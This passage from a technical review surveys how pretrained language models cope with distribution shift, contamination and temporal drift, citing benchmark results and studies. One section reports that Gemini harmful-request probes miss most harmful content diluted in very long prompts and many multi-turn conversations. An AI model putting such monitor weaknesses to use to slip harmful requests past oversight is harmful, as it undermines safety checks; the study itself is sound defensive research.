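Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger fine-tuned models lost less performance when the domain changed, especially in classification. The two findings are compatible because they are based on different measures. Larger models may mostly be moving along the trend line, where higher in-distribution accuracy shrinks the gap without adding effective robustness.

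BOSS suggests that size can help more than this on some hard tests. T5-3B, with almost four times as many parameters as T5-large, scored only 1.2 points higher on MNLI after fine-tuning, but 9.8 points higher on ANLI and 7.5 higher on ContractNLI. This pattern is what the rising side of the V would look like. T5-3B also scored 3.7 points higher on DynaSent, even though it scored slightly lower on Amazon reviews. But it scored 2.7 points lower on SearchQA, so the benefit wasn't general.

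Tests of particular skills show more clearly where increasing model size stops helping. CheckList, a method of behavioural testing, breaks a task into basic abilities such as handling negation, synonyms or the order of events. Some of its tests are simple examples that any competent model should get right. Others edit an input in a way that should either leave the answer unchanged or change it.

Gupta and colleagues applied 53 such tests to models trained to recognise duplicate questions on the website Quora. All 19 models scored above 89% on the ordinary test set, but their CheckList accuracy went as low as 51%. Every model scored below 95% on more than 55% of the tests, and on seven tests none scored above 60%. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off well short of a perfect score, and on several tests accuracy fell by 10% between one size and the next. Two newer models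 with 13 billion parameters, LLaMA-2 and TüLU-2, did no better than the older T5 with 11 billion.

Large models also still used some shortcuts. HANS is a set of sentence pairs that tests whether a model labels one sentence as following from another just because they share words. For example, "the judge near the lawyer slept" contains the unbroken sequence "the lawyer slept", but it was the judge who slept. After fine-tuning, the best score among the accurate models was 98.9% on the part of HANS that tests word overlap in general, but only 70.3% on the part with unbroken sequences like this one.

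Contrast sets require more precision. Each set contains an original test item and slightly altered versions, most of which have a different correct answer. "Consistency" is the share of sets in which a model gets every item right. Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B on nine collections of contrast sets from 2020 and a newer one, CondaQA. The model had been trained on examples from all of the tasks except CondaQA. The researchers reported results for all but one collection, on which prompting hadn't worked. The model's consistency was well below its accuracy on the original items, and asking it to reason step by step didn't raise consistency on any of the reported collections.

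Part of that difference is expected, because a model that gets each item right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will get both items in a pair right only 81% of the time. The comparison with earlier models is more informative because it uses the same measure for both. Flan-T5 was much more consistent than the 2020 models on film reviews and some reading tasks. On BoolQ and DROP, two other reading tasks, consistency did not improve as much as ordinary accuracy.

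### Edits by linguistic type

Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of testing to models with hundreds of billions of parameters in *FLUKE*. They used GPT-4o to make small changes to existing test items, each targeting one feature of language, such as spelling, word order, negation or dialect. People then checked the edits and worked out whether the correct answer had changed. Each task had about 100 altered items for each type of edit.

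Let oᵢ be 1 if the model gets original item i right and 0 if it gets it wrong, and let mᵢ be the same for the altered item. The instability score over N items is

U = (100 / N) · Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|.

U counts newly correct answers as well as newly wrong ones, on the grounds that neither should depend on the wording. So a score of 10 doesn't mean accuracy fell by 10 points. If five answers became right and five became wrong, accuracy would stay the same.

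The researchers compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems in words. Lower scores are better:

| Edit | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Active to passive voice | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Casual style | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| Average of 13 types | 10.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

Most of the benefit came between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the largest model was slightly less stable than the middle one. Results on negation barely improved. With about 100 problems per edit, one point is about one problem, so the differences between 22, 17 and 18 could easily be chance. The contrast with spelling is too large to dismiss as chance.

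Unlike the other edits, negation can change the answer. If "every pupil brings two pencils" becomes "no pupil brings two pencils", the original total is no longer correct. Models often answered as though the premise hadn't changed, which Otmakhova and colleagues read as a sign of memorisation. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so the original problems may well have been in the pretraining data.

Two models that reason at length before answering, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, did better on these maths problems, with negation scores of 7 and 9, compared with 15 for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Across all types of edit, GPT-5 averaged 1.6 and DeepSeek R1 averaged 2.0. Reasoning gave no such advantage with negation on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. All five models scored between 22 and 24 on that test.

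Other results varied by task. GPT-5 was more stable than a fine-tuned BERT at working out which person a pronoun refers to, with average scores of 7.7 and 12.7 (lower is more stable). BERT was more stable at finding names, scoring 7.4 against 9.3 for GPT-5 and 13.0 for DeepSeek R1. Telling GPT-5 which kind of edit to expect didn't consistently help. The trouble with negation is established for the generation of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the newest models in the study, which both date from 2025. Later models may have less trouble with it.

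### Shifts in real use

The people who use a model, and what they ask of it, also change. Seegmiller and Preum studied this with 192 combinations of training and test prompts, drawn from real conversations with OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. The overall loss rate of 73%, against models fine-tuned on prompts like the tested ones, hides a large difference between kinds of shift. These are averages over three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters:

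| What changed | Lost | Won |
|---|---|---|
| Time period | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 88% | 1% |

The remaining comparisons were mostly ties. A shift in time did limited harm, partly because the two models shared some training data. For example, one might have trained on months 0 to 2 and the other on months 0 to 5. Models lost more often as the time between the training and test prompts grew.

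The losses across user groups and regions are surprisingly one-sided, given that the models are versions of the same pretrained model. They also don't follow the measured size of the shift. By MAUVE, a measure of how similar two collections of text are, prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods. One possible reason is that frequent users often sent near-identical prompts built from a template, so a model fine-tuned on their prompts may have trained on prompts very similar to the test items, even though no exact prompt appeared in both sets.

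Larger size did not improve the result here either, since the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost to its counterpart about as often as the 7-billion version did. The larger version may still have given better answers than the smaller one, because each was compared with a model of its own size. These results concern models that developers fine-tune on a narrow group of users, and may not apply to a general-purpose model trained on many kinds of prompt.

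A similar weakness affects probes, which are small classifiers built on top of large models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful requests from Gemini's hidden states, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. A simple probe that averaged over the whole prompt, trained only on shorter inputs, missed 14% of harmful requests in short prompts and 99% in very long ones. Averaging dilutes a brief harmful passage among hundreds of thousands of harmless words.

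Training a more flexible probe on long prompts reduced its miss rate on them from 88% to 1%, but made training 22 times as expensive. New designs that respond to the most suspicious short stretch of text had miss rates of 3% to 5% without any long training examples. The best new designs still missed between a fifth and a third of conversations that became harmful over several turns, even though the training data included such conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% of them when researchers prompted it to judge them directly.

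## Do pretrained models hold up on text written after their training data ended?

Prompted models' high scores on BOSS may not be due to robustness, because the test examples may have appeared in their pretraining data. Yuan and colleagues consider a shift in time the only confirmed distribution shift for such models, so they recommend testing large models on data released after their pretraining data was collected.

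### How test items get into training data

Exact overlap means that a training document contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. Developers look for it by searching for shared strings, such as runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Near overlap is harder to find because the training document poses the same problem in different words. As *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out, deleting the original questions can leave behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic examples that lead to the same answers.

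Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for near overlap in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its data. They converted a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the data from later training stages, about 260 gigabytes of text, into vectors that represent meaning. For each test item, they picked out training passages with very similar vectors and used a Gemini model to judge whether learning to solve the problem in each passage would be enough to solve the test item. On a sample the researchers had labelled by hand, the Gemini model accepted at most 5.5% of the non-matches but missed up to 30% of one kind of match, so the search probably undercounts the overlap.

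The search still found a near duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. Standard filters, applied together, removed only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. At least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, also appeared word for word in the data for one training stage, an error that Olmo's developers have since fixed.

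The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, and any large collection of Python code is likely to include a solution. A model that learned the solution from the web has learned something useful, but its success on the exercise is poor evidence that it can solve unfamiliar problems.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much near duplicates raise scores by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or reworded. Training on similar passages that weren't duplicates barely changed accuracy. In a more realistic experiment, reworded duplicates made up only 4 in every 10,000 training examples, which the researchers estimated to be the natural rate. Accuracy on the other MuSR questions still rose by 10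 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and in two generations of Qwen, another family of language models.

A common check for test overlap compares a model's scores on duplicated and unduplicated items. It would have missed the problem here, because scores on both halves rose equally. However, the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so the experiment doesn't show that Olmo 3's published MuSR score is 10 points too high. It is also hard to tell whether the model had simply become better at reasoning, because the related benchmark they used to check this was so difficult that Olmo 3 scored 28%, where guessing would get about 24%.

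Newly written questions are a more direct check. Models did almost as well on the new Wikipedia questions that Miller and colleagues collected as on the original SQuAD questions, so their SQuAD scores were hardly inflated. But these models date from 2020 or earlier, and training corpora have since become thousands of times larger.

Text written after developers collected a large model's training data is the cleanest test of the model, because it can't have been in that data. Still, a new exercise may have the same solution as an old one, and a new web page may reproduce an old article. Test sets from different years can also differ in difficulty. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (Agarwal and Nenkova, 2021) gives the example of Twitter, which raised its character limit in late 2017. Tweets from 2018 are longer and contain more names, so a change in a model's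 score that year may have little to do with changes in the language.

### Changing facts

The answers to some questions change over time. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) pretrained language models on news ending in each year from 2012 to 2019, then asked each model 438 questions about who held particular government offices in 2019. Accuracy was substantially lower for models whose training data ended earlier. A model cannot learn an election result from training data that ended before the election, however good its general language skills are.

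A model's age matters less when the prompt contains the answer. Lazaridou and colleagues also tested two models on 10,000 questions about news articles from 2009, with each article included in the prompt. One model's training data ended in 2008 and the other's in 2009, and both scored 0.47 F1. This suggests that retrieval or web search can make up for outdated knowledge if it finds the right page. However, the models were given the right article, while a real search may return an outdated page or nothing useful. The two models' training data also ended only a year apart.

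Models can also be wrong about when a fact became true. In one example from *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025), a model correctly answered that a Korean dance was on UNESCO's heritage list, but dated the listing to December 2011 instead of November 2009. If a model doesn't know how long a fact has been true, it has little basis for suspecting that the fact is out of date.

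### Changing vocabulary

Lazaridou and colleagues measured the effect of new words and topics with perplexity. If a text has N words and the model gives word i the probability pᵢ after reading the words before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The researchers trained an outdated model on text up to September 2017 and a recent model on an equal amount of text that ran to the end of 2019. They tested both on the same 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019, which neither had read:

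| Test text | Recent model | Outdated model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6% |
| News (CustomNews) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 8% |

The increases depend on how much new text the recent model was trained on. About 35% of its CustomNews training data came from the test period, but only 6% of its WMT data did, which may explain why results differ so much between the two news collections.

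The gap widened over the two years, particularly for proper nouns and numbers, and for politics and sport. Enlarging the outdated model by 60% lowered its perplexity but didn't slow the decline. By the end of 2019, the smaller recent model was better than the larger outdated one.

The researchers also picked out 287 words that were common in the test documents but rare or absent in the training data, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning. On the WMT news, the outdated model's perplexity was 110 on these words, compared with 22 overall. It was 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document but 76 the second time if the first mention was still within the text available to the model, which could then copy the word. A Transformer can therefore handle a new name without further training if the name appears earlier in the available text.

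### Why better prediction may not improve classification

It would be natural to expect that reading recent text also makes a model better at classifying it. Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021), in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, tested this on comments from Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, over the 36 months from March 2017. They continued BERT's pretraining on a million comments about the news, either from a single month or from all 36. The task was to tell which of five political forums a comment came from, so random guessing would score about 20. These are the average F1 scores after fine-tuning on 20,000 labelled comments:

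| Continued pretraining | Labels from all months | Labels from the test month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| Comments from all months | 43.8 | 46.0 |
| Comments from the test month | 43.8 | 46.1 |

Labels from the test month added about 2.2 points, while unlabelled comments from that month added almost nothing over comments from all months. But the unlabelled comments did make BERT better at filling in hidden words. In every month tested, the model trained on that month's news comments was the best at predicting that month's political comments, but its perplexity averaged only about 1% lower than that of a model trained on comments from all months.

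Röttger and Pierrehumbert traced this improvement to individual words. Proper nouns made up 5% of the hidden words but accounted for 37% of the improvement, and the largest gains came from names in the news. In October 2018, for example, BERT became better at predicting the name of Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the US Supreme Court that month. But people in all five forums discussed him, so his name didn't help identify which forum a comment came from. Names that appeared in only one forum would have been more useful clues, but they occurred in just 1.3 comments on average.

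The forums often differed in how people discussed an event, and BERT couldn't learn much about that from comments on general news forums. Röttger and Pierrehumbert expect recent text to help more when decades have passed or when an event matters to only one of the classes, such as local news in a task that separates regional news sites.

Perplexity can also miss changes that matter. In Seegmiller and Preum's study of user prompts, perplexity barely distinguished shifted prompts from randomly chosen ones, even though models fine-tuned on prompts from one region or user group did far worse on prompts from another. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that the models were pretrained on so much text that few prompts had high perplexity. Perplexity averages over every word, whereas a task may depend on a few cues or on the form of the answer.

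### Changing relations between text and label

To find out how quickly labels go out of date, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on labelled examples from one period and tested it on another, for eight tasks. Write S(a→b) for the score on period b of a model fine-tuned on period a. They define

D(a→b) = [S(b→b) − S(a→b)] · sign(a − b).

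The part in square brackets is the target drop. The sign is negative for older labels and positive for newer ones, so if the loss grows steadily in both directions, the values lie on a single rising line whose slope is the number of points lost per period.

The slope was 7.7 for guessing a US politician's party from a tweet and 5.5 for guessing which of three publishers an article came from, but only 0.3 for predicting the star rating of a Yelp review. It was 1.0 for deciding whether a name in a tweet referred to a person, place or organisation. This task and the party task both use tweets, so the pace of change on Twitter can't by itself explain why performance on the party task declined almost eight times as fast.

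When trained on labels from 2015, the party classifier scored 91.4 on tweets from 2015 and 48.4 on tweets from 2020. Continued pretraining on tweets from 2020 raised the 2020 score to 50.8, while using labels from 2020 instead raised it to 78.0. Part of the decline is due to a change in the balance of labels. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the reverse was true by 2020. The relation between text and label probably changed too. A tweet attacking the president would have suggested a Republican author in 2015 and a Democratic one in 2020. Luu and colleagues did not try to separate these effects.

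Continued pretraining on scientific papers helped a model label technical terms in newer abstracts, but almost all of the gain came from the papers being scientific, not from their being recent. The task was to label each term as a method, a metric and so on. A model fine-tuned on abstracts from before 2000 scored 57.2 on abstracts from 2010 to 2016. Continued pretraining on papers from the later period raised this to 66.8, while papers from before 2000 raised it to 66.4. Fine-tuning on newer labeled abstracts helped more, reaching 72.5 without any continued pretraining.

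Agarwal and Nenkova reached a milder conclusion from four tasks in which the correct label for a text doesn't change over time. They found that pretrained models often did as well on later text as on earlier text. For instance, RoBERTa fine-tuned on tweets from 2014 to find names scored 67.5 on tweets from 2015 and 77.8 on tweets from 2019.

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the measure. The rise from 67.5 to 77.8 compares two different tests, and the 2019 test seems to have been easier, since every version of RoBERTa did much better on it than on the 2018 one. The effect of old labels is clearer from the final test alone. The table shows how many more points each model would have scored there with labels from the period just before the test instead of the earliest available:

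| Task | LSTM, random word vectors | LSTM, GloVe vectors | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in tweets | 13.8 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| Restoring capital letters | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | 22.0 | 21.9 | 5.0 |
| Section of a newspaper article | 20.6 | 9.7 | 8.4 |

The two sets of labels are four years apart for tweets and twelve for the other tasks. Newer labels helped every model, as Luu and colleagues found, but helped RoBERTa least. The GloVe column suggests that even pretrained word vectors reduce the performance lost by using old labels, except in sentiment analysis. RoBERTa's further advantage could come from its pretraining, its architecture or its size. Within the BERT and RoBERTa families, larger models usually depended less on recent labels.

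However, RoBERTa's pretraining data included text from the whole period of the tests, so its results show how well it copes with old labels, not how it handles text written after its pretraining ended. GloVe's data ended by 2014, and models using it did no worse on Amazon reviews from 2016 to 2018 than on earlier ones. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single task and a much older kind of model.

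Newer models also seem to cope fairly well with old examples. Seegmiller and Preum found that a shift in time did limited harm, even though prompts from different periods had an average MAUVE similarity of only 0.54, compared with 0.96 for random samples. In the pairs they read, later prompts tended to be longer and to specify the format of the answer.

### Updating a model

A developer can keep a model current by continuing to pretrain it as new text appears. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated this with 114 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, dating from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on the first release and then on each later one in turn.

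Models trained only on the newest pages lost much of what they had learned from older ones. Making old pages half of each month's training text, a technique called replay, prevented most of this loss, especially when the learning rate was also lowered over the years. The resulting model roughly matched seven models trained from scratch, one about every two years, with 2.6 times less computing.

But no method prepared the models for text from later months. Their perplexity on it was 16% to 18% higher than that of a reference model whose data ran to July 2024. In a comparison that used less training text, models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters had almost the same disadvantage relative to reference models of their own size. This agrees with Lazaridou and colleagues' earlier finding that larger models go out of date as fast as smaller ones.

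Replaying older text during training helped with questions about mathematics and with the documentation of NumPy, an older software library. It hurt performance on the documentation of PyTorch, a newer library, because much of the replayed text predated its release. Developers may therefore need different mixtures of old and new text for subjects that change at different speeds.

All of the time-based tests in *TiC-LM* used perplexity because the accuracy versions were too noisy. Given the Reddit results, these gains may not carry over to classification. On 22 tasks that don't depend on dates, the continually updated models averaged 49% to 50% accuracy, and the fully retrained model averaged 50.6%.

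Agarwal and Nenkova compared ways of updating a classifier. In self-labelling, a model fine-tuned on the old labels labels the new text itself, and a second model then trains on both sets. These are RoBERTa's average gains over using only the oldest labels, in F1 points:

| Task | Continued pretraining on new text | Self-labelled new text | New human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | −0.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
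| Sentiment | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Newspaper section | −1.3 | 1.0 | 5.8 |

The amounts of new text were small, which may be why continued pretraining did so badly. Self-labelling beat human labels at finding names, but it had an advantage in the comparison because the self-labelling model also trained on the old human labels. A model trained on both old and new human labels did better still. Self-labelling is also risky when the relation between text and label has changed, because the model that produces the labels will apply the old relation to the new text.

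Pretrained models therefore hold up best when names and topics change but the cues to the correct label stay the same. New facts require new text, which a developer can add through continued pretraining or supply in the prompt. When the cues change, as they did for political tweets, new human labels are the most reliable remedy. Perplexity can't show which of these problems a model has, so the developer needs at least a small sample of recent labelled examples to find out.

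## Why does pretraining make models more robust?

Researchers have proposed four reasons why pretraining makes models more robust: the amount of pretraining text, its variety, better learning from rare counterexamples in the task's training data, and better extrapolation to inputs that those data don't cover. A good explanation should also account for the limits of this robustness, such as the difficulty pretrained models have when the cues that predict the label differ from those in training.

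### Quantity of text

Hendrycks and colleagues report that GloVe was trained on about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT on only about 3 billion, yet BERT was generally more robust. The amount of data therefore doesn't explain BERT's advantage, though it could still matter when the training method stays the same. GloVe gives each word a single vector, whatever sentence it appears in, while BERT also learns how words affect each other's meaning.

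Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, kept the method largely the same. They pretrained RoBERTa models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and books, and compared them with the published RoBERTa Base, which was trained on roughly 30 billion words. They then fine-tuned each model on sentences that two rules would label the same way. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences labelled 0 had neither. They tested each model on new sentences where the rules gave different labels, to see which rule it had learned.

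Most models could learn the grammatical rules from unambiguous data. On the ambiguous data, every model except RoBERTa Base mostly followed the superficial rule, and RoBERTa Base often did too. The researchers then replaced a few training examples with counterexamples to the superficial rule. The 1-billion-word models switched to the grammatical rule when 0.1% to 0.3% of the examples were counterexamples. The 10-million-word and 100-million-word models needed 0.3% to 1%, and the 1-million-word models never fully switched.

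More pretraining text therefore reduced the number of counterexamples a model needed. The step from 1 billion to 30 billion words is weaker evidence for the effect of quantity alone, because RoBERTa Base's data also included news and other web text.

### Variety of text

RoBERTa's advantage over BERT Large may not come only from more varied training text, because RoBERTa also trained on far more text, about 160 gigabytes compared with BERT's 16. It also trained for longer, with larger batches, with different words hidden each time a passage came up, and without BERT's second training task, which involved pairs of sentences.

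Martin, Muller and colleagues (2019) came closer to separating variety from quantity in *CamemBERT*, where they pretrained French models with RoBERTa's design on corpora of different sizes and styles. A model trained on 4 gigabytes of web text did about as well as one trained on 138 gigabytes, and web text worked better than Wikipedia, which is more uniform. But these results came from ordinary tests, not tests under distribution shift. The models also still seemed to be improving when training ended, so longer training might have shown more benefit from the larger corpus. The model's successor, *CamemBERT 2.0* (2024), returned to increasing the amount of data and was trained on 275 billion tokens instead of 32 billion.

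In a similar comparison of newer models, *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) reports that pretraining on a large, varied collection of reasoning examples raised average scores by 9.09 points over pretraining on a smaller, less varied one. Size and variety again changed together, but adding the less varied collection to the larger one brought little further benefit on reasoning tasks.

In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) used artificial sequences to change variety alone. Each sequence contained a "fact", a pair of symbols that always went together, inside one of ten kinds of background. Each of the 100 facts appeared in only one kind of background at the lowest level of variety and in nine at the highest. The researchers then tested small Transformers on facts in backgrounds where those facts had never appeared.

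For some kinds of background, models trained with very little variety failed this test, and longer training didn't help. More variety made facts slower to learn, so a medium level worked best when training was short. The failing models were large enough for the task. Given the input and output vectors of a model trained on varied data, the rest of the network could learn a general solution from the same uniform data. Pretraining may similarly help fine-tuning by providing better starting weights, although sequences with three background symbols are much simpler than language.

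### Learning from rare counterexamples

The most direct evidence about spurious correlations comes from Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. In MNLI, the second sentence usually follows from the first if the two share most of their words. In HANS, it follows only half the time, so a model that relies on shared words scores about 50%. The researchers also trained models to recognise duplicate questions on Quora and tested them on PAWS, whose pairs have nearly the same words in a different order, as in "trains from Leeds to York" and "trains from York to Leeds". These are the accuracies:

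| Model | MNLI (in-distribution) | HANS | Quora (in-distribution) | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT Base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT Large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa Base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa Large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

The models in the first two rows have the same architecture, so the 12.6-point difference on HANS comes from pretraining. The original comparison of pretrained Transformers and older networks lacked this control.

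Among MNLI's 393,000 training examples, Tu and colleagues found 727 counterexamples, in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first but the second sentence doesn't follow. To find out whether pretrained models had learned from such examples, they took the pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow and removed those with the most word overlap. Once they had removed about 25,000 examples, or 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models scored near 50% on HANS, no better than a model without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples left HANS accuracy intact. Most of the 25,000 had high but incomplete overlap, so the pretrained models had probably learned from more than the 727 strict counterexamples.

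The mix of counterexample types also matters. About 85% of the 727 are the general word-overlap type, on which BERT Base scored 75.8%. It scored only 52.7% on HANS examples with unbroken sequences, such as "the lawyer slept" in the earlier example. Gupta and colleagues found the same weakness in larger models.

On PAWS, pretraining barely helped. Every model scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, and the BERT model without pretraining beat three of the four pretrained models. The Quora data contain 247 counterexamples, but models seem to need many more to do well on PAWS. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on HANS, the models quickly reached 100% accuracy, but with about 12,000 PAWS examples, they struggled to reach 90%. HANS sentences come from a few templates and average 9.2 words, while PAWS sentences average 20.7 words and have more complex grammar.

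Models also take longer to learn counterexamples than typical examples. BERT Base's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who uses only in-distribution accuracy to decide when to stop training will therefore stop too soon. With mislabelled data, however, stopping early helped. Wrong labels and rare counterexamples both look like exceptions to a general pattern, so stopping early enough to avoid learning the wrong labels may also keep a model from learning the counterexamples.

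*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) found larger effects of both model size and training time. On the word-overlap part of HANS, RoBERTa Base classified 9.7% of the counterexamples correctly after one pass through MNLI and 76.8% after six. RoBERTa Large improved from 81.4% to 92.4%. The models' MNLI scores rose by only 1.2 and 1.5 points, respectively.

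BERT Base improved on the counterexamples too, from 3.6% to 43.5%, but fell from 97.3% to 62.0% on the pairs where shared words gave the right answer. Its overall accuracy stayed close to 50%, so it had largely stopped using the shortcut without learning the task. Even the best model scored only 56.6% on PAWS.

Multi-task learning, which trains one model on several datasets at once, can help a model learn more from a few counterexamples. When Tu and colleagues trained models on Quora together with MNLI, HANS and another inference dataset, PAWS accuracy rose from 36.1% to 45.9% for BERT Base and from 42.6% to 51.7% for RoBERTa Base. On HANS, a similar mixture raised BERT Base's accuracy from 62.5% to 68.2% but didn't help RoBERTa Base.

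The extra datasets seem to have helped the model generalise from the few relevant examples it already had. They didn't work mainly by supplying counterexamples of their own. Removing 727 counterexamples from MNLI lowered BERT Base's PAWS score to 44.3%, about as much as removing random examples did. Removing just 228 from the Quora data lowered it to 38.2%, which wiped out most of the gain.

### Filling gaps in the training data

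Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue that pretraining helps where the task's training data leave the right behaviour open, but not where they point to the wrong one. They prove this for a linear classifier. Let x be an input vector, y a label of +1 or −1, and w the weights. Training minimises the logistic loss

L(w) = Σ ln(1 + exp(−y w·x)),

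where the sum runs over the training examples. With learning rate η, each step of gradient descent changes the weights to

w + η Σ [y / (1 + exp(y w·x))] x.

The bracket is a single number for each example, so every step adds some multiple of each training input to the weights. If a direction u is at right angles to every training input x, then u·x = 0 for each of them and the step leaves u·w unchanged. The part of w at right angles to the span of the training inputs (the set of all their weighted sums) therefore keeps its initial value.

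Inside the span, the loss has a single lowest point, and gradient descent with a suitable learning rate reaches it from any starting weights. The final weights are

w(final) = w* + (the part of w(initial) outside the span),

where w* depends only on the training data. Pretraining changes only the initial weights, so it can affect only the second term. The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum, which excludes data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly.

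Suppose a film-review classifier has two features. The first, x₁, is +1 if the review names actor A, −1 if it names actor B, and 0 if it names neither. The second, x₂, is 1 if the review contains "riveting" and 0 otherwise. Every training review names one of the actors, and none contains "riveting". By coincidence, 90% of the reviews naming A are positive and 90% of those naming B are negative.

Suppose pretraining gives initial weights of (0, 1.5), which correctly treat the actors as irrelevant and "riveting" as praise. Without pretraining, the weights start at (0, 0). Since x₂ is always 0 in training, the second weight never changes. The first rises until the predicted probability matches the 90% in the data, at ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. The final weights are (2.20, 1.5) and (2.20, 0), which give these probabilities that a new review is positive:

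| New review | With pretraining | Without |
|---|---|---|
| "Riveting", neither actor | 82% | 50% |
| Actor B, no "riveting" | 10% | 10% |
| "Riveting", actor B | 33% | 10% |

Pretraining teaches the model the meaning of a word that never appears in the training reviews. But fine-tuning has overwritten the correct initial weight for the actors, so the pretrained model still labels a riveting film with actor B as bad.

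The result changes if the two cues always occur together. Suppose every review naming A says "riveting" and every review naming B says "dull" (x₂ = −1). All inputs are then (1, 1) or (−1, −1), so each training step moves both weights equally and the data determine only their sum. The pretrained model ends with weights (0.35, 1.85) and the other with (1.10, 1.10). If a new review calls a film with actor B riveting, the pretrained model gives it an 82% chance of being positive, and the other model gives it 50%.

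When a shortcut and a genuine cue fit the training data equally well, the initial weights determine which one the model learns. Warstadt and colleagues created this situation with their ambiguous sentences. Pretraining doesn't always favour the genuine cue, though. Without the counterexamples in MNLI, most pretrained models still relied on shared words.

Tu and colleagues wrote that pretraining does not enable extrapolation to unseen patterns. This seems to contradict Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who nevertheless suggest that the two findings are compatible because a dataset with very few counterexamples nearly has a gap. A pretrained model may extrapolate better from those few counterexamples to similar ones, without being any less inclined to follow a shortcut that the data support. The linear model doesn't capture this, since even one counterexample can add a new direction to the span.

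### Tests on images

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested their theory only on image classifiers. They measured effective robustness against a baseline of models trained from scratch, so the scores reflect what pretraining adds. Pretrained models had almost no advantage when a colour tint predicted the label in training but not in testing, or when some classes became more common. They did much better than the baseline when the tint was entirely new or the test images were upside down. Pretraining helped with the misleading tint only when 90% of the training images had the tint of their class, which left few counterexamples.

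The same pattern appeared under less artificial shifts. The researchers compared 55 pretrained models with 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. On sketches of the same objects, some pretrained models had substantial effective robustness. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs much like the originals, the best gained only 1.8 points.

If pretraining can fill gaps in the fine-tuning data, that data may not need to cover every case, as long as it doesn't mislead the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this idea with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A classifier trained to recognise blond hair can therefore do well by relying on gender, but fail on blond men. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, on all of CelebA, and this gave little effective robustness.

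The researchers then built a set of 64 images from photographs of women and a copy of each with the hair colour changed. Fine-tuning CLIP on this set gave both high accuracy and high effective robustness, even though it contained no men. Models trained from scratch on such images also became more robust, but were much less accurate, even when trained on many more. The edited copies, a form of augmentation, removed the misleading cue, while pretraining helped the model extend what it had learned from women to men.

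Pretraining can also introduce unwanted sensitivities. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model pretrained on ImageNet remained sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on a task unrelated to them. A model trained from scratch on that task did not have this sensitivity.

### Needing fewer examples

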